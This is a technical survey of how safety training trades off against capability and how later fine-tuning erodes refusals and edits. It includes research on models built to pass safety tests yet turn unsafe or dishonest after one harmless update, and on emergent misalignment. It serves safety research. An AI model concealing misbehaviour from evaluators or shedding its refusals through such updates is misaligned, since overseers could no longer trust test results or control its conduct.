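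The loss of capability can be far larger for reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with 32 billion weights that was trained first in reasoning and then in safety. The safety training used 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or DirectRefusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning before the response, while DirectRefusal's contain a short, fixed thought and a refusal.

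| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline.

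Later results suggest that much of the safety tax is avoidable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's LoRA edits kept reasoning almost intact with data from the same DirectRefusal set. The rewriting method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* changed only the wording of the examples. On a smaller, 7-billion-weight version of the same model, ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model was trained on examples it had first put into its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, while the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. If refusing and reasoning competed for the same weights, rewording the refusals shouldn't have recovered three quarters of the loss. Some of the tax probably came from teaching the model to write and think in an unfamiliar way. As few as ten examples were enough to make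 it refuse, which suggests that it already had most of the ability to do so.

### Removing the part that harms known skills

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, accept that safety training may interfere with general skill and try to remove the interference at each step. Their method is a version of the orthogonal gradient methods from continual learning:

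1. Choose a few small datasets for the skills to keep. The main experiments used two, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each dataset, and turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of U.
3. Replace each safety gradient g by g − UUᵀg, which removes the part along those directions.
4. Recompute U every few steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

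If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference gradient points along the first axis, the model moves along (0, 4). To first order, this step leaves the reference loss unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction with that property reduces the safety loss faster. They describe this as a local result about the chosen losses, not a guarantee for all capabilities.

The method uses the slope of the reference loss, whereas CrispEdit uses its curvature. In the two-weight model from the beginning, the slope at the starting point is zero, so the method would have no reference direction to remove and would allow a first step along the steep axis as readily as along the flat one. It can help only where the reference loss already has a slope or develops one during training.

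Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples, first by fine-tuning and then by DPO. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: ordinary training | Qwen: with projection | Llama: before | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
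| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

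Projection helped most clearly with instruction following, where it prevented nearly all of Qwen's loss and more than half of Llama's. But Qwen's MMLU score fell further with projection than without it, and Llama lost a good deal of safety on WildChat.

The paper's headline figure is an average gain over the original model, which projection raised from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure is easy to misread because it averages relative changes, and SimpleQA scores are so low that a rise from 0.5% to 3.0% counts as 75 points of relative change. SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement for Qwen. If it were excluded, projection would have slightly lowered the average gain for Llama. Sun and colleagues advise reading the aggregate alongside the individual scores.

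For Qwen, the other methods protected instruction-following less well than projection. Averaging the weights from before and after training scored 60.4% on IFEval and only 73.4% on StrongReject. For Llama, averaging beat projection on IFEval, at 62.1%, but again scored lower on StrongReject, at 83.3%. With LoRA, IFEval scores fell to 29.4% for Qwen and 16.8% for Llama, which fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that LoRA doesn't protect instruction-following.

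### How both results can be true

Sun and colleagues' method does not depend on safety having its own subspace in the weights. It uses two reference gradients to rule out two directions among more than seven billion, so part of the safety gradient will nearly always remain. The method's success suggests that a few directions at each step account for part of the damage to general skill. The remaining directions can still serve both safety and general skill, as Ponkshe and colleagues found.

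The two groups also measured different kinds of skill. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to separate harmful behaviour from mathematics that the model was learning in the same update. Scores on MMLU, which tests what the model already knew, hardly changed in their experiments. Sun and colleagues tried to protect existing skills. A model could keep its old knowledge through an update even if the new skill and the harmful behaviour it learned could not be separated.

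Finally, the protected directions change during training. During DPO, Qwen scored 1.6% on SimpleQA without projection and 3.4% when Sun and colleagues recomputed the directions every five steps. When they computed the directions only once, at the start, it scored 1.5%, no better than without projection. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko saw a similar drift in their small transformer. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' view that directions can control behaviour in a particular model without forming a stable subspace.

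Niu and colleagues' method is harder to fit into this account, because they compute their projection only once, before training. But the projection filters a layer's inputs instead of its outputs, so it could separate the updates uaᵀ and ubᵀ from the earlier example. This is a conjecture, because the two groups used different training methods and tests.

Some of the benefit of projection in Sun and colleagues' experiments has no geometric explanation yet. Qwen's StrongReject score was 63.6% without projection, 72.6% with the directions recomputed every five steps, and 80.6% with them recomputed every two. Projection only removes parts of the safety gradient, so to first order it should slow safety training down.

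The protection also depends on which skills the developer thinks to include. With only the helpfulness gradient, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after DPO. With only the truthfulness gradient, it scored 3.2% but followed instructions less well than with both gradients.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Even if an edit spares general skills, it may change more behaviours than intended. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This suggests that one behaviour may be hard to change alone, even when the training data covers only that behaviour.

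The earlier linear example of a behaviour and a skill with overlapping patterns shows one way this can happen. Suppose the patterns for bad medical advice and for bad advice in general overlap by 0.9, and the training data contains only examples of bad medical advice. An edit that increased bad medical advice without affecting general advice would have to be more than twice as long as the shortest edit that affected both. In a linear model, gradient descent finds the shortest edit that fits the data, so by default it would make general advice worse too.

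*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could lead to a narrower change in a real model. Across 29 schedules on one model and one narrow dataset, no run learned the task as well as the others while staying better aligned elsewhere. Other models or datasets could behave differently, and a narrow solution may still exist that none of these schedules reached, but a developer can't count on ordinary training to find it.

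Mixing harmless examples into the training data is meant to keep the change narrow, but researchers disagree about whether it works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, on which longer prompts substantially change the measured misalignment.

Other measurements are fragile too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, the effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models went back and forth between aligned and misaligned as the training data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured amount of misalignment depends on who judges the answers, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss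 of capability.

The side effects of narrow training have some structure. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

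## How further training defeats protection that held at the start

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training, which can undo that training even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights safety training, after which it gave no unsafe answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. After about 25 training steps, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests.

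One defence is to find the directions in the weights that matter most to safety and keep later updates perpendicular to them. Max Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can fail, because training that starts out perpendicular to these directions may curve towards them. Such curving is possible, and the damage is hard to notice early. But their theorem depends on an assumption missing from its main statement, and a developer can block the drift it describes by removing, at every training step, the part of the update that lies along the sensitive directions.

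### Why a random update should be harmless

Max Springer and colleagues treat safety as the ability to keep. Their capability loss is the KL divergence between the aligned model's answers and the fine-tuned model's, and its curvature at the start is the Fisher matrix F. If an update of length η points in a random direction among n weights, it raises this loss on average by

η² Tr(F) / 2n,

where Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues. Suppose a model has seven billion weights, with a curvature of 100 along 100 sensitive directions and none elsewhere. The eigenvalues add up to 10,000, so a random update of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0000007. An update of the same length along one of the sensitive directions raises it by 50.

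Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Max Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals within a few steps. In another experiment they cite, changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. They fault the random picture because training updates follow the gradient of a task rather than random directions, and because the sensitive directions can change as the weights move.

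### Drift into a sensitive direction

Their *Alignment Instability Condition* describes when training should drift into the sensitive directions. Let M be the space spanned by the few directions in which F has its highest curvature, and P the projection onto M. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. The condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the curvature of F lies within M, and every direction in M has a curvature of at least λ.
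2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in M, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε for a small ε.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the gradient. The third part therefore requires the gradient to turn towards M during training. The factor F^½ emphasises the directions in which movement does more damage.

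If we treat training as a smooth descent, with t for the step size times the number of steps, the weights move by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term has no component in M but the second does, so the drift into M grows with the square of t. The capability loss grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of t.

We can follow this in a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. Let the capability loss be ½λx², so that only x matters to safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be

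−y − cxy.

At the start, this loss has a slope of −1 along y and zero along x, so the first step leaves x alone. But once y is positive, the slope along x is −cy, and training pushes x upwards at the rate cy. Since y is about t, x grows as ct²/2 and the capability loss as λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, this gives:

| Training time t | Drift along x | Rise in capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
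| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A developer who checked the model at t = 0.5 would find almost no damage. At t = 2 the damage is 256 times as large, but a developer who assumed that it grows in proportion to training time would expect it to be only four times as large. Max Springer and colleagues think this is why safety seems to collapse suddenly in experiments.

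In this example, γ = √λ × c = 1 and the loss is γ²t⁴/8. The paper's stated law multiplies γ² by λ again, which would make the loss here a hundred times too large. The formula derived in the appendix does not have this extra factor, because γ already includes the curvature.

### What the fourth-power law assumes

The theorem assumes that the starting model's output probabilities match the ideal answers exactly, which makes the slope of the capability loss zero. A model that still complies with some harmful requests has a nonzero slope, so further training can make it safer or less safe from the first step. An appendix relaxes the assumption but still requires the loss to rise at least as fast as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error.

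The law also holds only for a limited time, and the theorem doesn't specify how long. If the first gradient has even a small component in M, the time also has a lower limit, because the guaranteed drift is then γt²/2 minus a term proportional to εt, and this difference is negative at first. Nobody has shown that an actual fine-tuning run falls between these limits.

The coupling is also an assumption. In the example, x never moves if c = 0. The loss of alignment is inevitable only for fine-tuning tasks that turn the gradient towards M, although the paper describes it as structurally inevitable. A developer can't use the theorem to identify those tasks.

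There is a more serious gap in the treatment of small terms. The quadratic formula for the capability loss can be wrong by an amount that grows as t³, and for small t this is larger than t⁴. The example hides the problem because its capability loss is exactly quadratic. Suppose the capability loss is instead

½λ(x − cy²/2)²,

a curved valley like the one that defeated a fixed projection in the discussion of low-curvature editing. Its slope and curvature at the start are the same as before, so all three parts of the condition hold with the same numbers. But the fine-tuning path, x ≈ cy²/2, now runs along the valley floor. At t = 2 the loss has risen by about 0.0002 instead of 2. If the valley bends the other way, the damage is about four times as large as in the original example.

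Another appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions rotate. In that case, the law holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation. The harmless valley does not meet this extra requirement. Rotation matters as much as the drift in both valleys, although the main text describes it as a minor correction.

### What a fixed projection blocks

Max Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions gives only temporary protection unless the developer keeps updating the projection. This is true if the developer checks only the direction of the first step and then trains freely. But projecting every step, as CrispEdit does with its gradients, gives lasting protection against the drift in their theorem, even if the projection is never updated.

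In the example, removing the x component from each step keeps x at exactly zero, so the capability loss never rises, however long training lasts. The same is true for any fine-tuning loss, because steps with no component in M add up to a total change with no component in M, even if the gradient changes direction during training.

A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions turn as the weights move. In the curved valley, the projection makes the loss rise as λc²t⁴/8, as the drift did in the original example. Here the projection causes the damage, since training without it would have followed the valley floor. To avoid this, the developer would have to recompute the sensitive directions during training, and each step would still have higher-order errors.

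There is some evidence that the sensitive directions move. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the activation directions behind refusals in a Llama model with 8 billion weights during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. These directions moved steadily away from where they started, and harmful prompts activated them less and less. The experiment used harmful data, though, so harmless training may move them less. Sun and colleagues' projection also stopped protecting factual recall when they computed its directions only once.

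*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a defence that relies on a null space and uses a threshold to separate safe inputs from harmful ones. When training continued on safe data, the best threshold shifted early and then settled in all six combinations of model and dataset. Safe inputs mostly stayed above it, and harmful ones stayed near or below it. A developer could therefore keep the defence through this kind of training, but would have to set the threshold again afterwards.

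### What the experiments measured

Max Springer and colleagues tested parts of their account on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the first part of the condition requires. Some of this difference was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, and theirs had 4,096 dimensions for each part of the network.

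Next, they fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each weight change Δ. This is twice the rise in loss that the quadratic formula predicts. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for four of the datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
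|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The score mostly separated the datasets that did great harm from the harmless ones when the researchers trained all the weights. It missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked because they break safety. The paper also reports low overlap for the harmless datasets. That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics problems, which made Qwen almost as harmful as bad medical advice did.

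With LoRA, the score did not track harm in the same way. Max Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix computed before training can't include. They also think the coupling may matter more under LoRA.

They didn't measure the coupling because they thought it would take too much compute. They also didn't record how the loss grew during training, so the experiments don't test the third part of the condition or the fourth power. Computing the coupling may be more practical than they suggest. Hg is the Hessian applied to a single direction, which Granziol and Juarev computed for language models of similar size, although the developer would still need to find M.

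Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, did follow the drift during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 harmless instructions and measured its movement along "danger" directions, the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on harmful answers. At first the model moved quickly along these directions, from 0 to 6.0, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

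Wang and colleagues compare the drift and late collapse to leaving a safety basin. The collapse fits Max Springer and colleagues' account, but the drift doesn't, because under that account it should have sped up. However, Wang and colleagues' danger directions may not be the ones with the highest Fisher curvature, so drift along the highest-curvature directions could still have accelerated.

### Damage near the output

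Guo and colleagues explain the same collapse differently. They argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They studied the 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, each after safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that each of the four models answered unsafely after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, this share was zero for all four.

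| Model and safety training | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 100, LoRA | 5,000, all weights | 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 examples | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

They describe the loss of general ability as limited by comparison. That is fair for Qwen, whose MMLU score fell by three to five points after 100 examples, but Llama's fell by 14 to 16 points, so part of its collapse may be general damage. LoRA preserved both safety and MMLU scores much better with 100 examples, but protected safety less well with 5,000. A version of sharpness-aware minimisation also helped at first, though less than LoRA.

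A common explanation for the collapse is that a few training examples have gradients that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two published ranking methods. With the first method, the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples still answered 54% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 83% with random examples. With the second, one model did worse than with random examples. Low initial conflict therefore doesn't prevent the collapse. Max Springer and colleagues would expect this result, but the chosen examples may still have conflicted slightly with safety, so it doesn't show that coupling caused the damage.

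The curvature measurements are harder to explain with their theory. Safety training reduced the highest Fisher curvature for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, this curvature rose 11-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while the corresponding curvature for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. If curvature grows this much during training, a Fisher matrix computed before training will underestimate the damage.

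However, the rise in curvature may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. If p is the probability that a model starts its answer with a particular refusal word, the gradient with respect to that word's raw score is 1 − p. Its square is 0.0001 when p is 99% and 0.25 when p is 50%. The estimate therefore rises whenever refusals become less likely, whatever the reason. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time, so where the curvature changed may still be informative.

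To test the role of each layer, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where it begins its answer. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. A high figure is expected here, because only a normalisation and the conversion into words come after the final layer, so the copy transfers almost all of the safe model's first choice of word. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence of each layer's role. The fine-tuned model's internal preference for refusal words still rose through its later layers, but its preference for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

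Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

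*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied models that screen requests and answers for harm. It too found the largest changes in the later layers, though they were spread over roughly the last third of the network. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### Edited facts fade too

Later training can also undo edits that have nothing to do with safety. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, wrote false facts into GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. The model lost more of the edited facts than of the facts it had learned in pretraining. Editing had already reduced retention of the pretrained facts to about 80%, and it stayed near that level after fine-tuning.

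Edits in a null space can be especially fragile. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit, which constrains edits to a null space, with MEMIT, an older method that doesn't. After 100 edits to a Llama 2 model, LoRA training on common-sense questions reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93% to 58% and MEMIT's from 86% to 76%.

They suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite a null space because changes there don't affect the loss. But if changes there didn't affect the fine-tuning loss, its gradient along those directions would be zero and training wouldn't alter the edits. More probably, the directions are flat for AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample but not for the new training data. Constraining an edit to preserve old abilities doesn't protect the edit from later training.

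The results also vary widely between models. Training all the weights of GPT-J hardly affected 1,000 edits made with either method, but the same training in Llama 2 reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93% to 24%.

The two studies disagree about whether freezing the edited layers protects edits during further training. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth. The model kept edited facts just as well as pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. The edited weights stay the same in that case, but the layers that use their output change. The studies used different editing methods, which may explain the disagreement.

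### Models that pass the same tests but respond differently to training

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers before release, even with unlimited questions, can guarantee that its safety will last. In the paper, a model is aligned if it produces none of a set of forbidden input-output pairs. It is robust to an update dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that data. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, an aligned model need not be robust, and no one can tell from its answers whether it is.

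The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Replace two successive weight matrices W₁ and W₂ by

AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹,

where A is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients differ. Take the earlier model that computes w₁w₂x, once with weights (1, 1) and once with (10, 0.1). Both output 1 when x is 1. Now train each for one step of size 0.01 towards a target of 1.1, with half the squared error as the loss. The first model's output rises to 1.002 and the second's to 1.100.

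With more hidden units, A can also change how much the network's internal responses to two inputs overlap. Bakman and colleagues use this to choose an A for which a training step on harmless data produces a forbidden answer to an unrelated question. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units it has.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that ordinary training produces one. The condition on step size is also severe, since a large enough step can ruin almost any model. But their experiments used small steps. They trained fragile versions of two language models with an objective that rewarded safe answers at the current weights and unsafe answers after one step on 32 Alpaca examples. These are the shares of safe answers to AdvBench requests before and after a single step on different data:

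| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

A developer who compared the two Mistral models before the update would have chosen the fragile one. Dishonesty and supposedly forgotten facts also went undetected in the fragile models until the update. With a step one-tenth the size, however, Bakman and colleagues couldn't build a model that passed the tests and then failed after the update.

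*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a survey of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language models, summarises Bakman and colleagues' result as a proof that a model can pass every safety test and become severely misaligned after one harmless update. It doesn't mention that the ordinary models stayed mostly safe, or that the researchers built the fragile ones on purpose. It also repeats the claim that the capacity for hidden misbehaviour grows with model size, but the experiment behind that claim used a single Llama model and varied the rank of its LoRA adapters from 2 to 16. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether such extreme fragility arises in normal training.

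### Releasing an edited model for others to fine-tune

If a developer edits a model by Δ and a user's fine-tuning then adds a change u, a bound on the damage from Δ does not cover the damage from Δ + u. The quadratic approximation of the combined damage includes the term ΔᵀFu, where F is the curvature of the capability loss, and the developer can't compute this term without knowing u.

Projection protects a model only while somebody applies it. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can project every step, recompute the directions and test the result. Once it publishes the weights, users can train with any method, and most standard tools don't project the gradient. The company can advise users to train with LoRA, which may help with small datasets, but the protection weakens as the dataset grows.

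The developer can also fine-tune copies of the edited model before release and test those. This is more informative than testing only the edited model itself, but the result depends on the fine-tuning data. One fine-tuning step on GSM8K would have revealed little wrong with either fragile model, although a step on Alpaca would have exposed both.

Planning to repair refusals after fine-tuning may be more practical than trying to protect them in advance. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, so a developer could publish a small safety set for users to train on last. However, this repair lowered one Llama model's BoolQ score by more than ten points, and users who want a model without refusals can skip the repair.

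## Predicting and testing for lost capabilities

How far an edit moves the model's weights is a poor guide to the damage it does, and curvature gives at best a rough estimate. A developer can instead compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. The best predictor of forgetting that researchers have found is how much the outputs change on the task the model is learning, though it works badly for comparing different tasks. Measuring output changes also gives a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the loss landscape, but only for the kinds of prompts used in the measurement. For other kinds of prompts, the developer has to test the edited model, and the usual tests are too small or too lenient to show that an edit was harmless.

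### Which measurement predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and varied settings such as the learning rate. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

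Looking for the cause took more training runs than they could afford with language models, so they switched to a small network that recognised pictures of clothing and told even handwritten digits from odd ones. It answered with a digit, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

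| Change measured | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, from original to fine-tuned outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher curvature on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (straight-line distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

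Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of answers. Of these measures, the Fisher-weighted distance is the closest to the quadratic formula behind CrispEdit and similar methods. Although it uses data from the old task, it predicted forgetting much less well than a divergence measured only on the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated, for each digit, the correct labels closest in KL divergence to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting beyond keeping the outputs close to the originals. It does so by training on answers that already have fairly high probability under the model, whereas training on someone else's example answers can move the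 outputs a long way.

The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates. They don't know why divergence on a new task predicts forgetting on old ones, and they didn't test the largest models.

### Where the prediction fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting in their experiments was only 0.52. A linear fit would therefore explain 27% of the variation in forgetting. They trained models in three ways: imitating the model's own correct answers, imitating a larger model's correct answers, and reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the KL divergence on the new task, then the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

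| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, following instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, following instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
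| Qwen, general knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between the two kinds of imitation, the larger divergence goes with less forgetting in four of the six rows. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. Reinforcement learning on puzzles changed Llama's outputs more than imitating its own general-knowledge answers did (70.6 against 39.3), yet only the imitation reduced performance elsewhere, by 34.6 points.

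*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Divergence and forgetting rose together on one dataset, but on BioASQ, more divergence often went with less forgetting. Both patterns are tentative because each combination of model and dataset had six runs.

One explanation is that researchers measure divergence on the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that divergence on the new task tracks forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar, and that what matters is divergence on the old tasks' prompts. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. With one common method, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 70% accuracy on the tasks just after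 learning each one, but 56% after the last one. When they added a penalty for divergence on the current task to another common method, final accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4-billion-weight model but fell from 44.3% to 42.3% in a 2-billion-weight one.

A behaviour edit that works also increases this divergence on the behaviour's own prompts, because it has to change the outputs there. Reducing flattery from 90% of conversations to 10% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, on those prompts. A low divergence can therefore help to choose between two edits that change the behaviour equally, but by itself it may only mean that the edit didn't work.

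### A guarantee for outputs

Measured on the prompts whose answers should stay the same, KL divergence gives a firm limit. A right-or-wrong test divides all possible answers to a prompt into right ones and wrong ones, and a model's expected score is the total probability it gives to the right ones. Two models' scores can't differ by more than the total variation between their outputs. *Pinsker's inequality* limits total variation in turn:

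change in score ≤ √(KL / 2),

where KL is the divergence over whole responses, from the original model's to the edited model's.

Luo and colleagues prove a version that a developer can compute token by token. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses that the original model writes. If responses have 500 tokens and the divergence averages 0.0001 nats per token (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the total is 0.05 nats. The score can then move by at most √(0.05/2), or about 16 percentage points.

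This guarantee holds for any curvature and any length of edit, and unlike the bound from randomised smoothing, it applies to the model without added noise. It also covers every right-or-wrong score on those prompts, including ones nobody has thought to measure. But it is loose, because limiting the change to one point would require a divergence of 0.0002 per response, or 0.0000004 per token. For a chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a change of 71 points, and at 2 nats per response or more, the guarantee sets no limit.

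The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts included in the average. Even among those, a large change on a few prompts can occur despite a small average divergence, just as it can despite a small average loss. The developer also has to estimate the average from a sample. If one request in 1,000 is about drug interactions, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none.

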